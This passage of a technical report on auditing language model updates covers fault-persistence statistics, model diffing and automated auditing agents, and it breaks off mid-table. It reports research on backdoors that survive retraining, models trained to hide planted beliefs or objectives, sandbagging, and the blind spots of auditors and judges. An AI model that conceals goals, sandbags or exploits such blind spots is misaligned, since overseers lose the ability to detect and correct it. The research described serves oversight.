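To find out whether a fault survived an update, a developer has to test the model before and after with the same prompts, settings and definition of failure. Suppose the appliance company writes 1,000 questions about returns and counts an answer as a failure if it wrongly promises a 60-day refund. It then trains the model on coffee machines, replaying old conversations to limit forgetting. The old model fails on 60 of the questions and the new one on 52.

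### Failure rates and the persistence ratio

The failure rate falls from 6.0% to 5.2%. Dividing the new rate by the old one gives the persistence ratio:

$$R = \frac{f_{\text{new}}}{f_{\text{old}}} = \frac{5.2\%}{6.0\%} = 87\%$$

Cui and colleagues use this ratio for backdoors, with the attack success rate as $f$. It helps in comparing faults that started at different strengths, but it doesn't show how common each one is. A fault that drops from 100% to 40% has a ratio of 40%, while one that stays at 0.2% has a ratio of 100%, even though the first is still 200 times as common. If the old model failed only once or twice in the test, the ratio means very little, and if it never failed, the ratio is undefined. Zhan and colleagues avoid these problems by reporting the rate itself after each stage of training.

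A ratio can exceed 100%. In one of Cui and colleagues' models, the success rate of an edited backdoor rose from 49% to 55% over two rounds of clean training. That is a ratio of 112%, but their results list it as 100%. Capping the ratio hides cases where an update made a fault stronger.

### Following each prompt through the update

Two totals cannot show whether the same prompts still fail. A table based on Harmon's question-by-question counts can:

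| | New model fails | New model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model fails** | 48 (kept) | 12 (fixed) | 60 |
| **Old model passes** | 4 (new) | 936 | 940 |
| **Total** | 52 | 948 | 1,000 |

The total has improved, but 48 of the 60 old failures (80%) remain. With only 60 cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 68% and 89%.

It is not even clear that the total has really improved. The exact McNemar test uses only the prompts whose result changed, here 12 fixed and 4 new. If the update had no effect on the overall failure rate, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 is then

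$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{16}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16} = \frac{2 \times 2{,}517}{65{,}536} \approx 0.077$$

Chance alone would produce such a split about 8% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. McNemar's original approximation gives 4.6%, just under the conventional 5% threshold. This discrepancy is a good reason to use the exact version when few prompts change.

This calculation is two-sided, like the one in *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two models on Yiddish. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, prefer a one-sided test because they want to know only whether a model has got worse. A one-sided test for improvement would give a p-value of 0.038 here, but the company would have to choose that test before seeing the results.

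Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping prompts that are unlikely to change, since they make the test longer without helping to show whether the total moved. On one large benchmark, this removed nearly half of the questions and kept more than 85% of the changes. This is risky in an audit of faults, because a new fault may appear on prompts that the old model always passed.

A small p-value would not mean the fault was gone. If the update had fixed 12 failures and caused no new ones, p would be about 0.0005, but 80% of the old failures would remain.

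Multiple-choice tests need another correction, because a model can pass or fail by guessing. Harmon points out that two models guessing at random between two options would lose 25% of all questions from one to the other. Half of the first model's failures would then appear to persist, although neither model has any consistent tendency. For a test with $k$ options, Harmon's formula for the share of accidental changes in each direction is

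$$\frac{f_{\text{old}}\, f_{\text{new}}}{k-1}$$

With the company's failure rates and four options, that is about one prompt in 1,000. The formula assumes that a model picks evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer. A biased model favours the stereotyped option, so the correction works better for measuring lost knowledge than for measuring bias.

### Differences between groups

An average can improve while one group of users gets worse service. Ung and colleagues define forgetting as the accuracy before an update minus the accuracy after it. Their biased-forgetting score for a group $g$ is

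$$\text{BiasedForgetting}_g = \text{Forgetting}_g - \text{Forgetting}_{\text{all}}$$

Suppose customers with imperfect English wrote 200 of the 1,000 prompts. The old model fails on 20 of these and the new one on 23, so accuracy for this group falls from 90.0% to 88.5%, and forgetting is 1.5 points. Over all the prompts, accuracy rises from 94.0% to 94.8%, so forgetting is −0.8 points. The group's score is its own forgetting minus the overall forgetting, or 1.5 − (−0.8) = 2.3 points.

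The score combines kept and new failures, so the company should also fill in the transition table for each group. If all 4 new failures are in the imperfect-English group, the model must have kept 19 of that group's 20 old failures, compared with 29 of 40 for everyone else. But results from groups this small are very uncertain. Ung and colleagues usually report the worst-affected group. This tends to exaggerate the gap, because the largest of many noisy differences will be fairly large by chance.

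### The unprotected control

The company now knows that 80% of the old failures survived an update with replay, but not that replay preserved them. Training on coffee machines might have left the refund promise alone anyway. To find out, the company has to train a second copy from the same checkpoint on the same new data, without replay. Suppose this copy still fails on 30 of the 60 prompts:

$$\frac{48}{60} - \frac{30}{60} = 80\% - 50\% = 30 \text{ percentage points}$$

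Half of the failures survive this update without any protection, and protection accounts for the other 30 points. The old model cannot replace this control, because it shows only how common the fault was before the update, not how the new data alone would have changed it. If the unprotected copy had also kept 48 failures, dropping replay would not have helped, and the company would have needed to train against the fault directly.

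Both copies are tested on the same 60 prompts, so McNemar's test applies here too. In the least favourable case, 30 prompts fail only with replay and 12 fail only without it. The p-value is still about 0.008, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. The test does not account for random variation between training runs, which the company can measure only by repeating each update with different random seeds. Cui and colleagues' plain update was the right kind of control for their backdoor, but they do not report repeat runs.

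The two updates should differ only in the protection. But replayed examples take up part of each batch, so a copy trained with replay for the same number of steps sees less new data. It may also have learned less about coffee machines. To check this, the company can save checkpoints during the unprotected update and find one with the same coffee-machine score as the protected model. If that checkpoint also fails on 48 of the 60 prompts, replay preserved the fault mainly by slowing the update down.

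### Rare failures

Some faults are too rare for any of these measures. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, approximately

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No failures in 300 trials therefore still allows a rate of about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the number of clean trials needed to rule out a given rate at this standard:

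| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Comparing two models takes more prompts than testing one. Kaur estimates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. This estimate is for two unrelated sets of results, so fewer prompts may be enough if both models are given the same ones.

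These numbers also assume that every trial is independent. Developers often write a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that passes one version will probably pass the others. If each template has $m$ versions and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 25 versions of each template and a correlation of 0.1, the company's 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent prompts. For the same reason, five answers to one prompt do not count as five independent trials. Kaur counts a human tester's whole session as one trial if the tester chooses each prompt based on the previous answer.

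A published result of "0%" may include some failures, since four failures in 1,000 trials round to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a percentage without the number of trials or a rounding rule does not establish a count of zero.

For a very rare fault, better prompts help more than additional ones. Kaur gives the example of a testing procedure that succeeds against 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. When the aim is to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, one failed attempt with this procedure is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts. But a procedure that succeeds equally often against faulty and sound models provides no evidence. After an update, auditors can check their prompts on the old model. If the prompts never bring out the fault in a version known to have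 it, a clean result for the new version is little evidence that the fault is gone.

### Errors in the counts

An unchanged model can give different results each time it is run. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on the same benchmarks, with no deliberate randomness in its answers, 1.3% of the scores changed. Using different hardware or software changed 2.4–2.8%. The company's 16 changes amount to 1.6%, so it should run the old model twice before attributing them to the update. The old model's scores may change less often than Llama's did, because the benchmarks were much harder for Llama than the refund questions are for the company's model.

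Random variation in a model's answers also distorts the measured share of failures kept. Suppose 120 prompts each produce the refund promise half the time and the rest never do. About 60 will fail in a first test. In a second test of the same model, about 30 of those will fail again, along with about 30 others, so half of the original failures will seem to have disappeared. The large number of new failures would reveal the error. Running each prompt several times in both tests and comparing its failure rates avoids most of the problem.

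Then there is the question of who decides what counts as a failure. Few developers can read thousands of answers, so they use another language model as a judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes how its errors affect a measured rate. If the judge catches a share $s$ of true failures and correctly passes a share $c$ of acceptable answers, the rate it reports is

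$$f_{\text{judged}} = s f + (1-c)(1-f)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the corresponding correction, with $s$ and $c$ estimated from answers that people have labelled:

$$f = \frac{f_{\text{judged}} + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose the company's judge detects 90% of wrong refund promises but also flags 2% of acceptable answers, such as those to customers who bought before the policy changed. The corrected rates are then 4.5% for the old model and 3.6% for the new one, and the persistence ratio falls from 87% to 80%. If the new model words its promises differently and the judge detects only 65% of them, the new model's corrected rate is 5.1%, which is higher than the old model's.

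Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. Applying one model's calibration to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Those models came from different companies, and two versions of one model should be easier to judge consistently. Still, people should label a sample of answers from each version.

Which kind of error a judge makes matters as much as how many it makes. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 answers, but 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers that it had called safe. Those 13 came from a sample of 100 answers that it had called safe. If 13% of the company's 940 passes were also wrong, the judge would have missed about 122 failures, twice as many as it found.

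Judges are also better at detecting some faults than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found them more reliable on overt harm, such as violence, than on advice in regulated fields, such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges could perform little better than chance on answers produced by attacks. An easy partial check is to rescore a sample with a judge from another model family, as in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), where the second judges agreed closely with the first. Two judges can make the same mistakes, so this does not replace human labels.

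The prompts go out of date as customers' questions change. Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 questions are about coffee machines, and the new model fails on 15 of those and on 37 of the other 900. If coffee machines later make up half of all customer questions, the failure rate in use will be about 9.6%, not the 5.2% measured on the old prompts. The company can keep the old prompts to compare versions fairly and draw a fresh sample of customer questions to estimate how common the fault is now.

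Public benchmarks have a similar weakness. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

A failure rate misses faults that training has suppressed but not erased. A developer can measure these by counting how many examples it takes to bring a fault back, and comparing that with how many it takes to teach the fault to a model that never had it. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach with image classifiers, which needed only five examples to recover nearly all of their earlier accuracy.

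### Plotting the results together

Researchers have often combined gains and losses in one score. An early example for language models is FUAR, the ratio of forgotten facts to updated and acquired ones, which Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, introduced. For a single update, it is

$$\mathrm{FUAR} = \frac{\text{loss on facts that should stay}}{\text{gain on changed facts} + \text{gain on new facts}}$$

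Each term is a change in accuracy, and changes in the wrong direction count as zero. A score of 1 means the model forgot one fact for each fact it gained, so lower scores are better. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, a plain update scored 1.08 and replay scored 1.74, largely because the model with replay learned fewer of the changed facts.

A model that forgot nothing, learned a few new facts and corrected none of its outdated answers would have a perfect FUAR score of 0, because FUAR does not directly measure how many outdated answers remain. *Carpe Diem* (2023) scored outdated and updated answers separately, and found that most training methods left the two scores similar.

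Unlearning research has the same problem. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) divides a model's remaining usefulness by how much of the unwanted content it still reproduces. A model that scores 0.6 for usefulness and 0.2 for reproduction gets the same result as one that scores 0.3 and 0.1, although the second is half as useful.

The company would learn more from keeping three results apart. The first is the gain on coffee-machine questions. The second is wanted retention, the share of tasks the old model handled correctly that the new one still does. The third is unwanted retention, the share of old failures that remain. Suppose it also tries a lighter form of replay:

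| Update | Gain on new task | Wanted retention | Unwanted retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 38 points | 98% | 80% |
| Light replay | 41 points | 96% | 60% |
| No replay | 42 points | 90% | 50% |

The update without replay ranks last on an average of the first two columns, but first if the average also includes the share of failures removed, with equal weight. The ranking depends on the weights, and a single score doesn't show which weights were chosen.

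The results can be plotted with unwanted retention on the horizontal axis and wanted retention on the vertical axis. Each update is a point labelled with its new-task gain. The old model sits in the top right corner, at 100% on both axes with no gain, and the ideal update would be in the top left. A line through the three updates shows how each change in protection affects both kinds of retention. Going from full to light replay lowers wanted retention by 2 points and removes another 20% of the old failures. Dropping replay lowers wanted retention by 6 more points and removes only another 10%.

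*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar plot for unlearning, with forgetting on one axis, retained ability on the other, and a point for each share of the layers updated. Repeated training runs would add error bars to each point. Each fault needs its own plot, because an average could hide a dangerous fault that survived when several harmless ones were removed.

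## Comparing the updated model with earlier versions

A failure rate measures a fault that someone has already thought of. Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find what training changed, so it can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens it to checking a new edition of an encyclopedia by reading only the entries that differ from the current, trusted edition. This saves a lot of work, but the editor misses any mistake carried over from the current edition. In the same way, diffing misses faults that both versions of the model share.

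A developer can compare two versions by their answers, the scores they give to possible next tokens, or the values inside their networks.

### Paired answers

Comparing answers requires only the ability to send prompts to both models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat. For each prompt, a third language model listed the differences between the two answers. The team grouped similar differences and had a language model turn each group into a claim, such as that one version uses more tables. A judge model then checked every claim on 500 new prompts, which gave two figures:

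$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where the claim applies}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where it picks the right model}}{\text{pairs where it applies}}$$

A claim's accuracy and frequency can differ widely. In one test of a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the claim that the model gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 pairs). A developer who read only the most frequent differences could easily miss it.

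The method also found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The stable version used tables in 0.7% of its answers and mathematical notation in 5.2%, while the preview used tables in 13.9% and mathematical notation in 11.1%.

Researchers trained a Gemma model to assume that the user is a woman. Comparing it with an earlier version correctly showed that its answers were shorter and sometimes broke off, but did not reveal the assumption. A second method, which used a separate network to look for differences, also missed it. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts, few of which gave it a reason to.

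The opposite error is also likely, because a language model asked for differences will usually find some. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, guard against this with a blind test. They group prompts by topic, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one claim about how the two versions differ. Another model then receives the claim and a single new answer, without being told which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the claim's description of each version. The claim passes if these scores reliably separate the two versions.

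With 135 claims and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass by luck even if the two versions were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore apply a correction that holds the expected share of false claims among those that pass to 5%. They tested three kinds of change and report these average numbers of claims that passed:

| Change to the model | Personality prompts (135 claims) | Sentence completions (50 claims) |
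|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 |

As a side effect of the fact edits, the model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits was about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard yes-or-no personality test had shown almost no change.

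The result in the last row depends heavily on the prompts. A developer who used only the personality prompts would have concluded that unlearning had no side effects, but on sentence completions the model gave more incomplete and incorrect answers. At about $0.09 per claim, trying several sets of prompts is cheap. The method relies on typical answers, so it can miss rare failures. A claim that passes may also be partly wrong, because it often combines several differences and the test checks only whether the whole claim helps distinguish the versions.

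### Next-token scores

An update can make an answer more likely without making it likely enough to appear. To catch such changes, a developer can compare logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{new}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{old}}(x)$$

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts and records, at each of these 30,000 positions, the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. The tokens that appear most often in these lists indicate what the training was about, even though the texts are unrelated to it.

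The method was tested on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. It found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" appeared in the list at 12.5% of positions, and one of the beliefs was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate. Different texts revealed different beliefs. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

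Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs, which made the tokens easier to interpret. An auditor without that list who saw "Kotlin", a programming language, would not know that the belief concerned one particular feature of Kotlin code. The token lists also contained digits and common words such as "for" and "in". An auditor can best use the tokens as leads for writing more specific prompts.

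The method also worked on one of Cloud and colleagues' models, which had learned to favour cats from training on number sequences. "Cats", "kitten" and "pet" were among the tokens that rose most. Comparing the models can therefore expose a trait that is invisible in the training data. The comparison requires all the logits from both models, which must divide text into the same tokens. A developer has these logits for its own checkpoints, but an outside auditor can usually get them only for open models.

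### Internal activations

With access to the weights, a developer can compare the values inside the two networks, called activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on $N = 10{,}000$ unrelated web texts and average the difference at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five token positions $j$:

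$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{new}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{old}}_{n,j}\right)$$

They then interpret this average in two ways. The first converts it into the tokens it most resembles. The second adds a scaled-up copy to the new model's activations while the model generates text, which pushes the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

The team gave these activation results to GPT-5 and had it audit 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases when it could also test its guesses with five prompts of its own. Without the activation results, it identified the purpose in only 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

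However, these models had trained on very narrow data, which made them unusually easy to interpret. Adding one part of unrelated text to ten parts of fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, and broad chat training left few or none. Replay also mixes other material into the new data, so it may hide what an update has added as well as preserve what was there before, though nobody appears to have tested this directly. Methods that use logits may be less affected by this mixing. Kocher and colleagues' logit method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts of unrelated text to one of fine-tuning data, but they tested it only on small Qwen models with false beliefs about baking.

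A more elaborate approach is to train a crosscoder, a network that learns a shared dictionary of features (internal directions) for the earlier and updated models. Features that only one model uses may reflect what training changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to narrow fine-tuning and isolated features that caused the trained behaviour in ten test models. It outperformed other dictionary methods but only matched simpler methods that use no dictionary.

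False alarms are common in feature-level comparisons. A feature can keep its meaning while its direction drifts during training, and this drift can produce false positives, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings. Anthropic notes that one comparison can flag thousands of features, few of which may matter. Researchers can check a feature by suppressing or amplifying it and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

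### Asking the model what changed

Auditors could also prompt the updated model to describe how its behaviour has changed, which would take less work. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two models and measured how each differed from its source model in 13 categories of harmful request. They trained an add-on module that makes a fine-tuned model classify its own change in a given category as safer, riskier or neither.

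The table shows how often the answers were right for models and categories that the module had not seen in training:

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without the module | 22% | 32% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 48% | 51% |
| Simple classifier on the activations | 45% | 47% |
| Asking the model with the module | 56% | 52% |

Without the module, the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The module helped a lot, but Gemma with the module did barely better than giving the same answer every time. Unlike a classifier, the module can describe in words what changed, so it may help a developer decide what to test. However, these results are too weak for the developer to rely on its answers.

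### Why inherited faults cancel out

All these methods measure differences between versions, so they cannot detect a fault that is equally strong in both. Suppose the appliance company compares its customer-service model before and after the coffee-machine update. In the invented logits below, the first two rows show possible continuations of "You can return it within", and the third shows a word in unrelated text.

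| Next token | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| "30" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| "espresso" | 1.0 | 2.2 | +1.2 |

Both versions rate the outdated 60 days about 4.5 times as likely as the correct 30, but the only token that stands out in the comparison is "espresso". Comparing paired answers also misses the fault, because both versions make the same promise of a 60-day refund and the comparing model has no difference to list. If the activations behind the promise are also the same, subtracting them gives zero. Yoshida and colleagues' module has the same limitation, because it learns to describe shifts from the source model. A clean comparison with the last release is therefore no evidence that inherited faults are gone.

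A fault that has weakened slightly can be even more misleading. An auditor comparing the two versions could correctly list the earlier fall in wrong refund promises as an improvement, even though most of the original failures remained.

Slow drift is another problem for a company that updates its model often. If each update makes the model's tone condescending in one more answer per hundred, comparing each version with the previous one will show a change of only one percentage point, even though the total after 12 updates is 12 points.

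### Choosing a different reference

A comparison can reveal an inherited fault if the reference model lacks the fault or shows it much less often.

| Reference model | Faults it can reveal | Faults that still cancel out | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last release | Those new in this update | All that were inherited unchanged | The previous version |
| Older ancestor | Those acquired since then | Those the ancestor already had | An archived checkpoint |
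| Unprotected update from the same checkpoint | Those that protection preserved | Those that both updates kept | A second training run |
| Model without the suspected fault | Inherited ones, even from pretraining | Any other faults the two share | Access to a suitable model |

**Comparing the updated model with an older ancestor** includes every change made since that ancestor was saved, which might hide the one that matters. Minder and colleagues tested this by comparing chat models that had learned false facts with the original pretrained models instead of the ordinary chat versions. The traces of the false facts were fainter, but GPT-5 identified the facts about as well as it had using the chat versions. However, the models had learned these facts last, and a fault introduced midway through a long series of updates could be harder to find.

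An unprotected update, also the control for the refund measurements, is an example of what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a forked run, in which researchers continue training from one checkpoint in several ways that differ in a single factor. If the refund promise is common after replay and rare without it, the comparison will show the difference. If neither update changed how often the model makes the promise, both versions will make it equally often, and the comparison will again fail to reveal it.

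Forked runs also help the company avoid false alarms. It can train the same update twice, changing only the random seed, and compare the two resulting models. Any differences between them come from chance, so differences of similar size between the old and new models are weak evidence of a real change.

A model without the fault can come from another developer, but its activations are much harder to compare because the two networks represent concepts differently. Anthropic describes a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for features exclusive to each model. Researchers used it to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found a feature in Qwen for rhetoric aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing this feature led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. Comparing successive versions of Qwen would not have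 revealed the feature if they all shared it equally.

The same comparison shows why candidate features need checking. Amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama produced claims of US superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The feature can cause the behaviour, but there is little evidence that it shapes Llama's ordinary answers.

Paired answers avoid the technical difficulty and need only prompt access to the other model, but they are less useful when both models share the fault. The conflicts between old and new facts that Hossain and colleagues found were rarely common to all their models, so another model is often a good reference for this kind of outdated answer. Shared stereotypes are harder to detect this way. The two base models in Liu and colleagues' tests differed by only 2.5 points, although both were more than 15 points above the ideal.

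### Estimating what a fix left behind

When an update was meant to remove a fault, the version from just before the fix is a particularly useful reference. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use it to estimate how often the fault still occurs when it has become too rare to count. They combine the two models' next-token probabilities into

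$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{old}} + \alpha\left(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}\right) - \log Z$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the new model and $\alpha = 0$ the old one. Positive values go beyond the old model, further away from the fix, and make the fault more common.

In their main example, a Qwen model learned to compare secret codes in a way that does not leak information through timing. Two thousand answers from the fixed model typically contain no failures. At $\alpha = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or about 12%. The token probabilities in those failures also show how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with $\alpha$. If it fell by 1.5 per unit (an invented figure), the estimate for the new model, 5.5 units away, would be

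$$0.12 \times e^{-5.5 \times 1.5} \approx 0.00003$$

or about 3 failures in 100,000 answers. This assumes that the slope stays roughly constant over the whole distance. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with at most about 1,000 labelled answers, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands.

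The developer must already know the fault and have a reliable way to recognise it. The method also needs full next-token probabilities from both versions, and it works only if the update actually made the fault less likely. For any two tokens $u$ and $v$, the combined model shifts the old log-odds by

$$\alpha\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(u)}{p_{\text{old}}(v)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(u)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}\right]$$

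If the coffee-machine update did not change the odds of "60" against "30", the bracketed term is zero, and no value of $\alpha$ will make the wrong refund period more likely relative to the right one.

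## Testing the updated model for inherited faults

Comparing two versions of a model can't reveal a fault that both share, so a developer looking for inherited faults also has to test the new version on its own. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 frameworks for training models with reinforcement learning. Thirteen include some way to check whether a new checkpoint has gained ability, but none includes what the survey calls risk auditing, which looks for behavioural regressions, unsafe behaviour and exposure of private data.

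Developers therefore have to assemble the checks themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a sequence of fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and finally adversarial auditing, a deliberate search for bad behaviour. The table lists seven checks that suit an updated model, roughly in order of cost.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
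| Rerunning known faults in new words | Faults that someone has already recorded | Everything else |
| Standard tests for bias, harmful compliance and old facts | Common faults that nobody has reported | Groups, topics and facts outside the test |
| Long conversations and tool use | Faults that build up over time or appear only in actions | Situations the tester did not set up |
| Automated auditors | Unlisted faults that show in conversation | Rare faults, and faults the model conceals |
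| Reading the training and replay data | Visible bad examples, before they do harm | Faults already in the weights |
| Internal probes | Faults that no longer show in the answers | Faults with no examples to train the probe on |
| A short round of harmless training | Suppressed faults that return easily | Faults that only other data would revive |

### Known faults and standard tests

The first check needs a list of every fault found in earlier versions, with the prompts that revealed it. The appliance company would keep its refund questions on the list even after a release passes them, because a suppressed fault can return in a later update. The company should also keep some of the prompts out of all training. A model trained on corrected answers to the listed questions may pass those and still promise 60 days to a customer who asks for help writing a complaint.

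Software can do much of the slow work of rewording prompts. Bloom, an open-source tool from 2025, generates tests of a chosen behaviour from a short description. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to confirm that its models had learned a planted behaviour. Its software wrote 50 scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, and a language model scored each response from 0 to 10.

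The standard tests cover common faults that are not yet on the list. To test for bias, the company can send the same complaint several times, changing only the customer's name or the quality of the English, and compare the refunds offered. A test of harmful compliance should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch over-refusal. Each outdated fact needs an undated question and two dated ones, as in the shipping-company example, because the undated question alone would not show whether the update damaged the model's knowledge of the past.

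Some faults take more than one exchange to appear. *AuditBench* includes one model that becomes drastically more cheerful over a conversation and another that becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. A test made of single questions would probably miss both. Tool use also needs its own tests, as Composer's invalid commands showed. A customer-service model might explain the 30-day limit correctly and then enter a 60-day refund in the order system, so the tester has to check what the model did as well as what it wrote. These tests take more resources because a whole conversation yields only one independent trial.

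### Searching for unlisted faults

An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model and reports what seems wrong. Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and see whether someone who doesn't know what it is can find it. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise two games with human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that aim, and three of four teams discovered the aim. The other game, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

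People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* replaces them with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The team planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two others to train the models not to admit to it. Combining the methods gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

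| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many prepared openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's part | 53.2% |
| Many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

A second language model wrote the inputs for the three best tools. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent seldom used them well. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

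Petri, an open auditing tool, expands short instructions into long conversations and scores the results. Its total was low, but its effect depended on the fault. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of them followed up Petri's suggestions instead. An auditor could avoid this by running the two searches separately. Petri's standard instructions are also mostly about high-stakes sabotage, so the appliance company would need to write others about refunds and customers.

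The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Faults inherited from old customer conversations resemble those of the hardest group in origin, although nobody has trained the model to hide them. Using chat alone, the agent reliably found behaviours that showed up in ordinary answers, such as flattery. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. Every model in the benchmark had a planted fault, so the results do not show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound one.

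Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured false alarms in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They fine-tuned GPT models on eight harmful datasets, each of which passed ordinary content filters, and on five harmless ones. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 could use the training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning, and it gave each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows how many audits of harmful models the agent got right when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless ones.

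| What the auditor could use | Harmful fine-tunes detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
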